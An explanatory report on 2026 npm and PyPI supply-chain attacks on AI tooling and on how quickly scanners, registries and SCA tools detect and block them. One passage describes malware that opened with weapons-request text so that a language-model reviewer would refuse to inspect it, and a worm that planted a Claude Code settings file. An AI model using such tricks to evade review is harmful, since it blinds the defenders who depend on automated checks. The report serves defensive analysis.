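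The arrangement also let the attacker change the malware for every Mastra package at once by uploading another version of `easy-day-js`. But if npm had removed only 1.11.22, the same version range would have given new installs the harmless 1.11.21, and every Mastra package would have been safe to install until the attacker uploaded a replacement. Defenders who looked only at the Mastra packages had more than 140 releases to deal with.

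In *Over 140 popular Mastra npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack*, an analysis for the security company Aikido, Makari counts 141 packages republished between 01:15 and 02:00 UTC. The Hacker News gives 88 minutes for the whole campaign. That is between one and a half and three releases a minute, so a script almost certainly did the publishing. The upload of 16 June doesn't count towards the exposure window because that version was harmless, but it gave observers a day to notice an unknown account uploading a copy of a famous library.

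### ChainDrop, where stolen tokens opened new windows

On 4 August 2026, an attacker who controlled maintainer Jared Wray's GitHub account released a malicious version of keyv, a JavaScript library for storing data. It carried a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself without further help. Likhith (2026) named the worm in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, an analysis for StepSecurity. This attack took longer to prepare than the Mastra attack. Unit 42 (2026), the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the domains the worm used for stolen data were registered on 22 May. The malicious code was already in keyv's public repository 32 minutes before the release.

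When someone installed an infected package, a script ran before the installation finished and searched the machine for credentials. If it found an npm token, it checked whether the token could publish packages without a second login factor. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) reports that the worm, like the npm worm of March, then went through every package the token's owner could publish. It added its own files and install script to the newest version of each, raised the last part of the version number by one, and published the result. The packages still worked normally.

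Cycode's *No install required* (2026) found that keyv 6.0.0 reached few people automatically, because projects commonly specified `^5.6.0`, which excludes version 6. Keyv's roughly 150 million weekly downloads therefore greatly overstate how many machines were exposed to this first malicious release. The attacker's release of `cacheable-request`, another of Wray's packages, was numbered 13.0.20, which fell inside the common range `^13.0.18`, so projects could install it automatically.

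Likhith's timeline supplies the times below, except for the advisory on keyv, which is OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026).

| Time (UTC), 4 August | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:35:00 | Attacker releases keyv 6.0.0 |
| 09:38:13 | Worm releases its first package from another publisher |
| 10:09 to 10:28 | Attacker releases ten more of Wray's packages |
| 10:39 | npm starts removing malicious versions |
| About 11:15 | npm returns keyv's users to 5.6.0 |
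| 11:19 | OSV publishes the keyv advisory |
| 13:20 | Worm has reached 433 packages from other publishers |
| 18:10 | Two malicious versions are still the newest of their packages |

The worm may have found a victim, stolen a token and published with it in the three minutes and 13 seconds after the keyv release, but the attacker may already have had tokens to use. Likhith says only that the credentials came from earlier victims, and few machines would have picked up keyv 6.0.0 automatically. Unit 42 also found GitHub repositories with the worm's marker going back to 11 May.

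By 10:39, when npm began its removals, the worm had started publishing in eight other namespaces (the prefixes under which organisations group their npm packages). Those eight account for 205 of the 433 packages. Each infected package's exposure window began with its own upload, so removing keyv 6.0.0 did not close the others. keyv's window lasted about an hour and 40 minutes, but `@picsart/ai-sdk` 3.32.2 was one of two malicious versions still available at 18:10, more than seven hours after the worm first published in the `@picsart` namespace.

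A single token can also expose users of the same package several times, because removing one malicious version doesn't stop an attacker from publishing another while the token still works. Unit 42 was analysing one infected package when a newer malicious version appeared six minutes after it, and another came 70 minutes after that. Counts of malicious versions differ, probably because the worm kept publishing while people were counting. Likhith counted 2,212 by 13:20, while the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages* gives over 1,300.

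Faster removal does slow a worm, even though it can't save the earliest victims. A worm keeps growing as long as each infected publisher passes it to more than one other publisher on average. That number depends on how many people with a usable token install an infected package before it disappears, so it should be roughly proportional to the length of the window. Suppose each publisher infects three others when the window lasts 90 minutes. Cut the window to 25 minutes and the average falls to about 0.8, and the worm dies out. (These numbers are only an illustration, and the proportion breaks down if most victims install in the first few minutes.)

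ChainDrop could also spread in a way that npm could not stop. It planted settings files in code repositories so that opening the folder in the VS Code editor would run the worm. Elastic Security Labs found that, with the right kind of stolen GitHub token, it could plant these files in up to 50 branches of each repository it could reach. The worm planted a similar file for Claude Code, and several analyses warn that starting a session would infect the machine. However, Unit 42 found that in its sample this file led to a copy of the loader whose payload was missing, so only the VS Code method worked.

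### Whether a window of minutes makes an attack harmless

A registry that ends an attack within minutes prevents real harm only if several conditions hold.

A small team will often avoid installing a malicious release that is available only briefly. If its one pipeline makes an unpinned install once a day at a random time, the chance of hitting an eight-minute window is about one in 180, compared with roughly one in nine for a window as long as LiteLLM's in March. A company with 100 such pipelines has a 43 percent chance of at least one infection in eight minutes, and should expect ten or eleven infections in two and a half hours. Shorter windows clearly help, but a large organisation can't count on missing them.

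For quick removal to limit the harm, the malware would also have to need more time than it gets. Huntress's 89 seconds already include the install and the download and launch of the trojan. The trojan then sent the attacker a list of files and running programs and checked for new commands every minute. On Windows it restarted at each login. On Linux it was not set up to survive a reboot, and Huntress suspects the attacker was targeting build machines, which may exist for only a few minutes and are valuable for the secrets they hold during the build. The attacker gains little more from such a machine if the release stays up all day. When Sophos published its analysis, it had found no sign that the axios attackers had followed up on their access, though that was early.

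Removing a malicious package doesn't necessarily stop new infections. Caches and container images keep old copies, and the label that tells npm which version is newest may still point to a malicious one. When Cycode wrote its account of ChainDrop, npm had reset that label for only three versions, so people who upgraded to fix the problem could have installed the worm again. Unit 42 warns that resetting the label also doesn't change lock files written during the attack.

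Finally, attackers can keep whatever the malware took after the package is removed. npm removed the Mastra packages and revoked the attacker's right to publish them, but Sonatype's *easy-day-js npm Campaign Targets Mastra as Malicious Dependency Attacks Grow* (2026) warns that removing the package isn't enough for anyone who has installed it. The master key that LiteLLM exposed in May still worked for an attacker more than four months later.

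## How malicious releases are found, and how quickly

Security companies and researchers run scanners that follow PyPI's feeds of new projects and releases. Sonatype says its scanner flagged the malicious LiteLLM versions uploaded in March within seconds, yet PyPI received its first report 79 minutes after the first upload. Detection speed depends on how well a scanner can tell a malicious release from a harmless one and how long it takes for an alert to lead to a block.

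### What a scanner can check

A scanner can start with a release's metadata (its name, publisher and declared dependencies) without opening any code. PyPI now flags likely typosquats when someone creates a project (PyPI, 2025), but that does little against a hijacked package. A change in how a project publishes, such as a release from outside its usual build workflow, can still be a warning sign. However, this check would have missed the malicious LiteLLM version in October because LiteLLM's own pipeline built it.

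Comparing a release with the previous version is more useful against a hijack, because most of the code stays the same and the attacker's additions stand out. It would have exposed the startup hook in LiteLLM 1.82.8, but not the Mastra attack, which only added a dependency.

Attackers can also spread the change over several versions. The Hacker News' *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (2026) describes `spellcheckpy`, whose first three versions contained malicious code in a compressed file of Basque word frequencies, but nothing that would run it. Version 1.2.0, released on 21 January 2026, added the trigger. Comparing it only with the previous version would have revealed the trigger but not the malicious code.

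Static analysis reads the code without running it. GuardDog, an open-source scanner from Datadog, has rules that trace data from a sensitive source, such as the computer's name, to an outgoing web request. Harmless and malicious packages are hard to tell apart because they use the same functions. For example, the JavaScript function that runs a build script can also open a connection that lets an attacker type commands. A scanner that flags every use of such functions raises many false alarms, but requiring strong evidence of bad intent causes it to miss attacks.

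A sandbox run installs the package in an isolated environment and records what it does. This helps when the code is scrambled, since the code has to unscramble itself to run. Sandboxing takes longer, though, and malware can wait until the test is over. It can also be dangerous for the tester, as it was for the security company whose scanner ran the Anthropic model's package in July.

Language models can read code and judge whether it fits the package's stated purpose. Attackers have already tried to block this kind of review. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud ‘Hades’ variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports that the malware began with text asking for help with biological and nuclear weapons, apparently so that a model reviewing the file would refuse. Socket's researchers noted that ordinary static rules still worked. A review system can also treat a refusal as a warning sign, since harmless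 packages have little reason to contain such text.

### Eleven npm detectors on the same packages

The developers of most detectors report impressive results on their own data. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 tools on the same 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. The malicious packages came from research datasets and security advisories, and three experts reviewed them. The harmless ones were the latest versions of heavily downloaded packages.

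IntelGuard, which gives a language model similar examples of known malware to compare with the code, did best. It caught 93.8 percent of the malicious packages, and 98.2 percent of its alarms were correct. GuardDog, which doesn't use a language model, caught 89.9 percent, and 97.0 percent of its alarms were correct. Packj's static mode, which flags a package for using any of 56 functions, caught 98.7 percent but also flagged 6,234 of the harmless packages, about 86 percent.

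The gap between the two language-model tools is more surprising because both used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI, a published method that Guo and colleagues rebuilt from its description, caught only 44.4 percent. It asks the model to challenge its first judgement, which often made it reverse correct detections. It also stops after 20 files, so it missed malware deeper in large packages. Socket's commercial service may do better than this rebuilt version. Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4.1 mini, so a current one would probably improve on at least SocketAI's result.

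GuardDog took 2.55 seconds per package, Packj's sandbox mode 17.9 and SocketAI 146, differences that matter when thousands of releases appear every day. Guo and colleagues suggest running GuardDog on everything and a language model only on what GuardDog flags, but the model then never reviews what GuardDog misses. When they required GuardDog and IntelGuard to agree, which has much the same effect, the pair caught 86.3 percent, less than either tool alone.

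The benchmark does not closely match the 2026 attacks on AI tooling. Only 232 of its malicious packages are classed as credential theft, which was among the hardest categories to detect because legitimate login libraries use the same functions. Trained detectors can also become outdated quickly. One model caught 87 percent of the malware from 2021 but 39 percent of the malware from 2023. By then the malware had become simpler, so it looked more like ordinary code.

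### Why most alarms can be false

Almost half the packages in that benchmark were malicious. On a real registry, malicious releases are rare, and even a small false positive rate (the share of harmless releases that a scanner flags) produces many false alarms. This is the base-rate problem:

share of alarms that are correct = (m × c) ÷ (m × c + h × f)

Here m is the number of malicious releases, c is the share of them the scanner catches, h is the number of harmless releases, and f is the false positive rate.

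A study with researchers from the software company SAP supplies realistic numbers for PyPI. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, built a detector that counts features such as suspicious function calls and encoded text, and ran it on 91,949 releases that appeared over 37 days in spring 2025. To establish which were malicious, they used two public databases and checked the detector's alarms by hand. That gave 216 malicious releases, about one in 425. (The counts in their results add up to 91,824 releases, slightly short of the stated total.)

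At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the detector should wrongly flag about 92 of some 91,600 harmless releases. It actually flagged 81. It also caught 92 malicious releases, so 53 percent of its 173 alarms were correct, and it missed the other 124 malicious releases. The detector can be set to raise more or fewer alarms, and the results vary enormously:

| Allowed false positive rate | Malicious releases caught, of 216 | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are correct |
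|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 77 | 0.9 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 2.2 | 53% |
| 1% | 180 | 21 | 19% |
| 10% | 196 | 247 | 2% |
| 30% | 208 | 743 | 0.8% |

In the npm benchmark, IntelGuard wrongly flagged 108 of 7,288 harmless packages, or 1.5 percent. At its benchmark error rates, if 100,000 releases contained the same share of malware as PyPI, it would catch about 220 of 235 malicious releases and wrongly flag about 1,480 harmless ones. About 13 percent of its alarms would be correct, compared with 98 percent on the benchmark. The real figure would probably be higher, because popular packages like those in the benchmark trigger more false alarms than most, but it would still be far below 98 percent.

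PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. Maintainers interviewed for an earlier study said they could spare about 20 minutes a week, at roughly a minute per alarm. Montaruli and colleagues conclude that their detector stays within this limit at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, since the false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week. But maintainers don't know in advance which alarms are false, and checking all 173 would take about 33 minutes a week. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, checking every alarm would take three hours a week.

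A company can use a less selective setting because it needs to check only the packages it uses. Montaruli and colleagues tried the detector, set to the 10 percent rate, on 1,596 releases of 584 packages used by a large software company. It raised 46 false alarms in 37 days, a little over one a day. None of the packages came under attack in that time, so the trial measured how many false alarms a company would have to handle but not how many attacks the detector would catch.

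### Detectors on live uploads

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MALGUARD*, also tested a detector on new PyPI uploads. They trained it on which sensitive functions are most central to a package's code, then ran it on 64,348 packages collected over about five weeks. MalGuard flagged 144, and reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious, of which PyPI had removed 109 by the time of writing. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were test uploads and six were pranks, such as a package that displays "Crazy Thursday" messages. The reviewers examined only the flagged packages, so the trial can't show how much malware MalGuard missed.

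*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PyGuard, a tool that looks for sequences of actions typical of malware and uses a language model to judge unclear cases. In a trial between March and June 2024, it flagged 233 packages, 219 of which PyPI confirmed as malicious. It averaged 34 seconds and 2.3 cents per package. At the spring 2025 rate of about 2,500 releases a day, checking one day's releases in sequence would take almost 24 hours and cost about $57, so a few machines working in parallel could cover all of PyPI without much delay.

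A more thorough review takes longer. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents unscramble code, look up web addresses and write a report. It caught 98.4 percent of 500 malicious packages on the first attempt and wrongly flagged two of the 2,475 harmless packages it finished reviewing, or 0.08 percent. At PyPI's base rate, about three quarters of its alarms would be correct, but with only two errors in the sample, the actual false positive rate could easily be twice as high. The median review took four and a half minutes. In March, a Mac installed the malicious axios release and ran its trojan within that time.

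CHASE also examines only a package's install script, its main file and the Python files that the main file imports, so it would not examine a startup hook like the one in LiteLLM 1.82.8. Toda and Mori propose using fast scanners to clear most packages, CHASE to examine the rest and people to make the final decision.

GuardDog appears in all of these studies, and its results show that a detection rate means little without the false positive rate and the test data. It caught 89.9 percent of malicious packages in the npm comparison, 85.4 percent in Toda and Mori's test and 82.6 percent in Gao and colleagues'. In the PyGuard study it caught 94 percent on one dataset and 68 percent on newer packages. Montaruli and colleagues report only 6.6 percent because they allowed it to flag just 1 percent of harmless packages. In Toda and Mori's test it flagged 8.2 percent of harmless packages, which on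 PyPI would mean about 200 false alarms a day.

### From an alarm to a block

Since March 2024, any logged-in PyPI user has been able to press a "Report project as malware" button (PyPI, *Malware Reporting Evolved*, 2024). Before that, people reported malware by email, and PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) counted 1,303 email threads by mid-August 2023. Trusted reporters, whom PyPI calls Observers, can also submit reports directly from their own software. PyPI (2024) found that the structured reports sped up the easy cases and left more time for the hard ones.

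Until August 2024, the main tool for a PyPI administrator who agreed with a report was deleting the project. Deletion is practically irreversible, so the administrator had to be sure. Quarantine, which PyPI introduced that month, blocks installation and stops the owner from changing the project, but an administrator can undo it. Yanking a release, an older option, only discourages its use, and people can still install it. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* explains that the controls had to be simple because administrators often work at night, at weekends and from a phone.

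By the end of 2024, PyPI administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and cleared only one, whose owner had removed scrambled code that broke PyPI's rules. With so few mistakes, PyPI could perhaps block projects on weaker evidence, although most of the quarantined projects were probably new packages with few users, and wrongly blocking a popular one would disrupt far more people. If PyPI wrongly blocked LiteLLM for four hours, about 400,000 installs would fail.

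PyPI designed quarantine to apply to whole projects because most malware came as a new project with a single release. It considered blocking individual releases but postponed the idea, calling a malicious release of an established project a rare edge case. The 2026 attacks were of this kind. In November, an attacker uploaded a second malicious release of Microsoft's `agent-framework` two minutes after PyPI blocked the first. The original design would have locked the whole project, so PyPI had either blocked only the release or lifted the block quickly.

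Automatic quarantine lets PyPI act when no administrator is available. The rule as first proposed required reports from two Observers, or from one Observer and one ordinary user, and reports from any number of ordinary users counted as one. This keeps a group of pranksters from taking down a legitimate project, but it also means that quarantine has to wait for an Observer's report. LiteLLM drew 13 user reports in March. Under the proposed rule, those reports would not have triggered a quarantine without an Observer, although PyPI may have changed the rule before then.

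PyPI measures its response times from when someone reports a package. It handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66 percent of them within four hours and 92 percent within 24 hours. The remaining 160 or so took up to four days. These are good figures for such a small team, but the four-hour category is too wide to show whether a response came in time. PyPI quarantined both LiteLLM and `telnyx` within four hours of the first report, so both would count among its quicker responses.

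Much of the delay is probably time spent waiting for an administrator. According to Socket, PyPI's safety engineer Mike Fiedler reported in 2024 that administrators resolved over 90 percent of issues within 24 hours, and that over 95 percent of those took less than a minute of work. If that still holds, a better scanner would save little time at this stage, while having an administrator on duty when a report arrives, or an automatic rule, would save hours.

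The workload is also growing faster than the staff. PyPI gained about 360 new projects a day in 2025, and Larson counted more than 900 a day in 2026. He also counted over 2,800 malware reports between the 2025 and 2026 PyCon US conferences. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook notes that Fiedler was still the only full-time safety employee in 2026, with help from volunteer administrators and outside reporters.

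### What a vendor's median can show

Security companies quote much shorter times. Socket's reported median detection time is under six minutes, and it flagged axios's malicious dependency six and a half minutes after the upload. Such speed matters most to the company's own customers, whom its product can protect before PyPI acts.

A median detection time that a vendor calculates from its own catches leaves out the attacks it missed. Montaruli and colleagues' detector needs less than a second per package, so the median for the 92 malicious releases it caught would be under a second, even though it missed 124 of the 216. Unless a vendor also reports the share of attacks it caught, a reader can't tell whether its scanner is fast and thorough or fast because it only catches the obvious cases.

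The vendor would also have to report false alarms, because a scanner that flags every upload detects all malware immediately. It would have to say which event it counts as detection, because an automatic flag can come long before a person confirms it. A more informative figure would be the share of attacks on a list compiled by others that the vendor had flagged, and blocked for its customers, before they first tried to install the malicious release.

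### The engineer with the frozen laptop

PyPI learned of the March LiteLLM attack in a much less orderly way. Callum McMahon, the FutureSearch engineer whose laptop froze, investigated the crash with an AI assistant and identified the malware about 40 minutes after the download. Judging by the times, his email was probably the first report PyPI received.

The AI assistant helped McMahon investigate a crash he had already noticed. This was in some ways easier than scanning every upload, because there was no base-rate problem. A frozen laptop with thousands of Python processes is strong evidence that something is wrong, so the assistant only had to help find out what. More developers can now investigate crashes this way without being malware specialists, so more people should be able to make useful reports.

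The malicious `agent-framework` releases in November did not cause such a crash. TechRadar credits PyPI with spotting the intrusion but does not explain whether a scanner, a trusted reporter or a user flagged it first.

### Malware that does nothing during the test

Most checks examine one package at a time. The December 2026 work on DevGating concerns code that stays inactive when tested alone. A sandbox that installs only the package containing this code records normal behaviour, and a scanner that reads only that package may not find enough to raise an alarm, however fast either tool runs.

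Some earlier malicious packages relied on harmful code that they did not contain. Of the 19 malicious packages that PyGuard missed in its main test, eight had malicious code only in a package they depended on, as Mastra's did in June, and another six fetched their code from elsewhere while running. The "Hades" packages included `langchain-core-mcp`, named to look like part of the LangChain framework for AI applications. Its startup hook searched the machine for malicious code that was not in the package, and Socket's researchers suspect that the attackers planned to install that code separately.

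Checking a package together with its dependencies would catch some of these, but the result would hold only for the combination tested and could change with the next release of any dependency. Testing an application's full set of packages is more realistic for the company that runs the application than for a registry, which can't know which packages its users will install together.

The fast detections of 2026 mostly involved malware that acted as soon as a machine installed or ran it, so they are weak evidence of how quickly quieter malware is found. Toda and Mori cite a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and had been on PyPI since March 2021. Researchers discovered it in November 2024, after 37,100 downloads.

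## What software composition analysis can do in time

A finding that a release is malicious protects a company only if something in the company acts on it. In many companies, a software composition analysis (SCA) tool does this. It lists the packages and exact versions that a system uses and compares them with a database of versions that other people have already found to be vulnerable or malicious. If a system uses `litellm` 1.82.8 and the database includes that version, the tool raises an alert. It doesn't judge the package's code, so it can't flag a release that nobody has added to the database.

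Other security tools work at different points. A registry scanner examines the contents of new uploads, and its findings help fill the databases that SCA tools use. Endpoint security responds to what programs do on a computer, which is how SentinelOne stopped the LiteLLM malware on a customer's Mac in March, after the package had reached the machine. A package firewall checks each package before download and can block it. Vendors often sell several of these together, as Aikido does with dependency scanning, malware detection and device protection, so a company that has bought "SCA" may have any mixture of them.

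SCA was developed to deal with vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker might exploit later. With a vulnerability, a database entry that arrives a day late usually does little harm, and upgrading fixes the problem. A malicious release has often done its damage by the time it is listed, but the alerts still present upgrading as the fix. Safety's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), an entry in a commercial SCA database, recommends updating to the latest safe version. It also warns users to replace their credentials, but a busy developer who only updates will close the ticket while the stolen credentials still work.

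### Six delays between an upload and a response

An SCA alert comes at the end of a chain:

time to response = detection + advisory + feed update + next scan + alert + human action

Someone has to identify the release as malicious and write an advisory, a machine-readable notice that lists the bad versions. The SCA vendor then copies the advisory into its database, which is the feed update. After that, the tool has to run its comparison and send an alert, and a person has to read the alert and act on it. Installs of the malicious release continue during all of these steps.

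The LiteLLM attack of 24 March shows how long the early steps can take. *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026) reprints the advisory from Python's own advisory database, published at 16:15 UTC. GitHub's advisory came out the next afternoon, according to OSV's copy of it (2026), and GitLab's dependency-scanning database (2026) also dates its entry 25 March. OSV's *Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)* (2026) records when a shared database of malicious packages added verdicts from other organisations, including one from Package Analysis, an automated project of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body.

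| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since first upload |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March, 10:39 | Attacker uploads 1.82.7 | 0 |
| 10:52 | Attacker uploads 1.82.8 | 13 min |
| 11:15 | Package Analysis verdict on 1.82.8 | 36 min |
| 11:58 | PyPI receives its first report | 1 h 19 min |
| 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the project | 2 h 32 min |
| 16:15 | Python's advisory appears | 5 h 36 min |
| 22:11 | Malicious-packages database imports Google's report | 11 h 32 min |
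| 25 March, 14:25 | GitHub's advisory appears | 27 h 46 min |
| 26 March, 09:50 | Malicious-packages database imports the Package Analysis verdict | 47 h 11 min |

Python's advisory appeared three hours after PyPI blocked the project. Even an SCA tool that checked the advisory database every second could not have prevented any installs during the exposure window.

Package Analysis, an automated system, apparently identified 1.82.8 as malicious 23 minutes after its upload and 43 minutes before anyone told PyPI, but its verdict took almost two days to reach the shared database. OSV gives 11:15 on 24 March as the publication time of its entry, probably because it uses the time of the earliest verdict. Anyone who measures advisory lag from that field will get 36 minutes, even though the entry seems to have had no content to publish until 22:11.

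The same OSV entry lists October's malicious LiteLLM release, 1.107.0, but the import time is 29 October, eight days after the attack. The imported verdict, from Amazon's scanner, was that it found no code that steals credentials or runs remote commands, which contradicts OSV's own summary of the three files that do both. Another advisory may well have covered 1.107.0 sooner, so eight days isn't a fair estimate of the general lag, but the delay shows that a tool relying on a single feed can be badly behind.

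Commercial databases can be much faster. Snyk warned its customers of the March attack with its own database record, a banner in its product and an email. But it still takes time for a scan to run and for someone to read the alert. Suppose a build installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 at 12:30, the company's SCA tool picked up the 16:15 advisory during a scan at 02:00 the next day, and a developer saw the alert at 09:00. The attacker would have had the credentials for more than 20 hours.

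### How often a scan falls inside the window

Many SCA tools run on a schedule. Aikido rescans its customers' projects every night, and after the attack on Microsoft's `agent-framework` in November it recommended also running a manual scan. Aikido estimated that the exposure window was about 45 minutes. One daily scan at a random time would have a 3.1 percent chance of falling inside a window that long (45 of 1,440 minutes).

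That figure is generous, because the scan would also need a database that already listed the release:

chance ≈ (minutes of exposure − minutes until the database lists the release) ÷ minutes between scans

If the entry appeared 20 minutes after the upload, the chance would fall to 1.7 percent. It would be zero for LiteLLM in March if Python's advisory were the only source. Real scan schedules also aren't random. A scan that runs at 2 a.m. local time would have fallen inside the November window in Karachi, but not in London or New York.

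Hourly scans would raise the chance to 75 percent, again assuming an immediate database entry. But a scheduled scan usually finds a package only after some machine has installed it. Scanning more often lets someone respond sooner, which helps if the malware keeps running, but it doesn't undo a theft that took a few seconds.

### What vendors mean by real-time SCA

Software composition analysis can use a streaming feed of advisories. The vendor stores a list of each customer's packages and compares it with every new advisory as soon as the advisory arrives. This removes the wait for the next scan, which averages 12 hours with a nightly schedule. The delays in detecting the attack and writing the advisory remain, and the stored list has to be accurate. If a project's requirements file contains only `litellm>=1.80`, the list can't show which version a build installed at 12:30 unless the build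 recorded it.

Vendors also use the term for checks on pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a team reviews before accepting them. When an update bot proposes a new version of a dependency, the SCA tool looks it up and can block the merge. This works well for projects with lock files, because new versions then enter through a pull request. But the project's own tests may install the package before the result comes back. Some installs never involve a pull request, such as the one by the Cursor editor that exposed the March attack.

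Only a tool that blocks downloads looks up a package before it is installed. A package firewall can do this as a proxy for all registry requests or as a wrapper around commands such as `pip install`.

An internal mirror can also keep malicious releases out, if the company controls what goes in. Many mirrors store whatever a machine requests, including malicious releases. SafeDep recovered the malicious `guardrails-ai` release from a PyPI mirror in May because the quarantine hadn't yet reached that mirror. A curated mirror holds only versions that someone has approved. Eric Paulsen of Coder recommended one to Help Net Security after the November attack. Mike McGuire of the security company Black Duck gave similar advice in SC Media's *PyPI repositories targeted by malicious 'Chimera-Sandbox Extensions'*, about an earlier package that targeted AI developers. Curation needs staff, though, and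 a malicious release can still get in if the check before approval misses it.

### Releases that nobody has judged yet

A firewall will have flagged some releases as malicious and cleared others. A new release is in neither group for the first minutes or hours after upload, so the company has to choose how the firewall handles it during that time.

Letting a new release through avoids delaying developers but exposes them until a verdict arrives. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security companies spotted the malicious release in the October attack within six minutes. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) gives the package's normal traffic as about 23 million downloads a week, or 2,280 a minute. If a third to a half of installs took the newest version, as in March, between 4,600 and 6,800 malicious copies were downloaded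 in those six minutes. PyPI served the release for 1 hour 44 minutes, which at the same rate means 79,000 to 119,000 copies.

Blocking every release until it has been judged avoids those early installs. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026) reports that Takumi Guard, an install proxy from the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security, holds new PyPI releases for three days, and that the company says no user of the service was harmed in October. The delay would have protected those users even if no scanner had examined LiteLLM, as long as someone noticed the attack within three days.

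A firewall can also hold a release only until a scanner has finished checking it. This delays developers by minutes instead of days, but the result depends on the scanner. If Amazon's text on 1.107.0 reflects its scanner's result, a firewall that relied on that scanner would have released the malware as clean.

False blocks are the price of a strict policy. How many a company should accept depends on the relative costs:

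blocking pays if: cost of a malicious install > cost of a false block × false blocks per correct one

The detector that Montaruli and colleagues tested on PyPI raised about 47 false alarms for each correct one when they allowed it to flag 10 percent of harmless releases, and about four when they allowed 1 percent. If each false block takes up an hour of somebody's time, the looser setting saves time overall as long as a malicious install creates more than 47 hours of work. Replacing every credential that a build system can reach could easily take longer than that.

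This calculation makes strict blocking look better than it is, because most malware on PyPI comes in obscure packages that a company would never install. The large company in Montaruli and colleagues' trial got 46 false alarms and no attacks. Such a company accepts false alarms to guard against a rare event, and the trial's 37 days were far too short to measure how rare it is.

The harm done by a false block also depends on how the firewall blocks a package. If it removes a suspicious version from the list that pip receives, pip installs the previous version and most developers won't notice. If it refuses the download, the build fails. Removing the version does less harm, unless that version contains an urgent security fix. Developers who lose an afternoon to a false block may start looking for ways around the firewall.

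### Ways around the check

Some installs bypass the firewall unintentionally. In October, the attacker's release also went out as container images. Help Net Security reports that the Docker images tagged `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` contained the malware from 11:46 until 14:20 UTC, which was almost an hour after it had left PyPI. A firewall that checks only Python packages would not have inspected them. In March, LiteLLM's official image was safe because it was built with pinned dependencies.

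Dependencies can also come from outside the registry. In May, attackers compromised TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. They left the install scripts of `@tanstack/react-router` untouched and added one optional dependency, which SafeDep traced to a malicious commit in TanStack's own GitHub repository. npm fetched that commit from GitHub and ran its build script, so a tool that checked only npm packages would have had no record of the added code.

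A wrapper protects only the commands it wraps. A coding agent or an editor plugin that calls another installer, or the same one by a different path, downloads directly from PyPI. A proxy has the same gap unless the company's network blocks direct connections to public registries. Paulsen advises companies to block outbound connections to anything outside an approved list, which would also make it harder for malware to send data out. This block wouldn't stop malware that sends data to an approved service such as GitHub, where the TanStack malware could upload stolen credentials.

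### Turning off install scripts

Package managers can reduce the damage by refusing to run code during installation, even when they don't know which releases are malicious. npm 12, released in July 2026, does this by default. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains that npm now ignores dependencies' install scripts unless the project has approved them. npm also refuses dependencies from Git repositories and from web addresses outside the registry, which would have stopped the TanStack trick.

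Before v12, npm automatically compiled any package that contained a file named `binding.gyp`, which let attackers run code at install time without declaring a script. Gooding's *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (2026) describes a series of attacks that used such a file to get past scanners that read only the script fields. The new version blocks this automatic compilation too, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) had announced in June.

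npm 12 skips unapproved scripts, prints a warning and completes the install. A stricter setting, meant for build systems, makes the install fail instead. Packages that need compiling, such as the image library `sharp`, still install but then break when a program tries to load them, so users have to approve them. The approval tool lists the command each script runs but not what that command does. If an attacker hijacks a package that a project has already approved, the package's new script may run without further approval.

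The change also takes time to reach users. Gooding notes that another package manager, pnpm, had turned install scripts off earlier, and that the npm team hoped to bring version 12 to the existing long-term releases of Node.js, which usually comes with npm. The ChainDrop worm spread through an install script on 4 August, four weeks after version 12 came out, so many machines were evidently still running such scripts. Gooding writes that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran at install time, which makes the change a large improvement where people adopt it.

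Turning off install scripts would not have helped against most of the attacks on Python AI tooling, because Python wheels have no install scripts and startup hooks run without them. The October release of LiteLLM had two startup hooks. According to OSV's summary, one was a `.pth` file that started the credential stealer, and the other was a file named `sitecustomize.py`, which Python looks for and loads at every start. The second file fetched new code from the attacker every hour. Python's plan to stop running code from `.pth` files doesn't cover `sitecustomize.py`.

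Startup hooks also complicate the search for infected machines, because an SCA tool that runs on the infected copy of Python triggers the malware. A safer scan reads the files from outside that Python installation, for example by examining a container image without starting it.

The malicious code in the May releases of Mistral and `guardrails-ai` ran only when a program imported them. SafeDep found 15 lines added to `guardrails-ai` that downloaded and ran a second program, but only on Linux. A test that only installed the package would have recorded nothing unusual.

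### Does detection within minutes protect users?

Security companies often suggest that it does. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Somebody identifies a malicious release within minutes.
2. The verdict reaches the tools that control users' installs almost as quickly.
3. Most users install the release later than that.
4. Their installs go through those tools.

There is good evidence that the loud attacks of 2026 were identified quickly. Identification took six minutes in October, and Package Analysis needed 23 minutes in March. Quiet malware takes far longer to find, but if it stays dormant for a month, it hasn't stolen anything before then, and a verdict on day 20 may still be in time. This requires somebody to find the code before it activates and the company to then find every copy.

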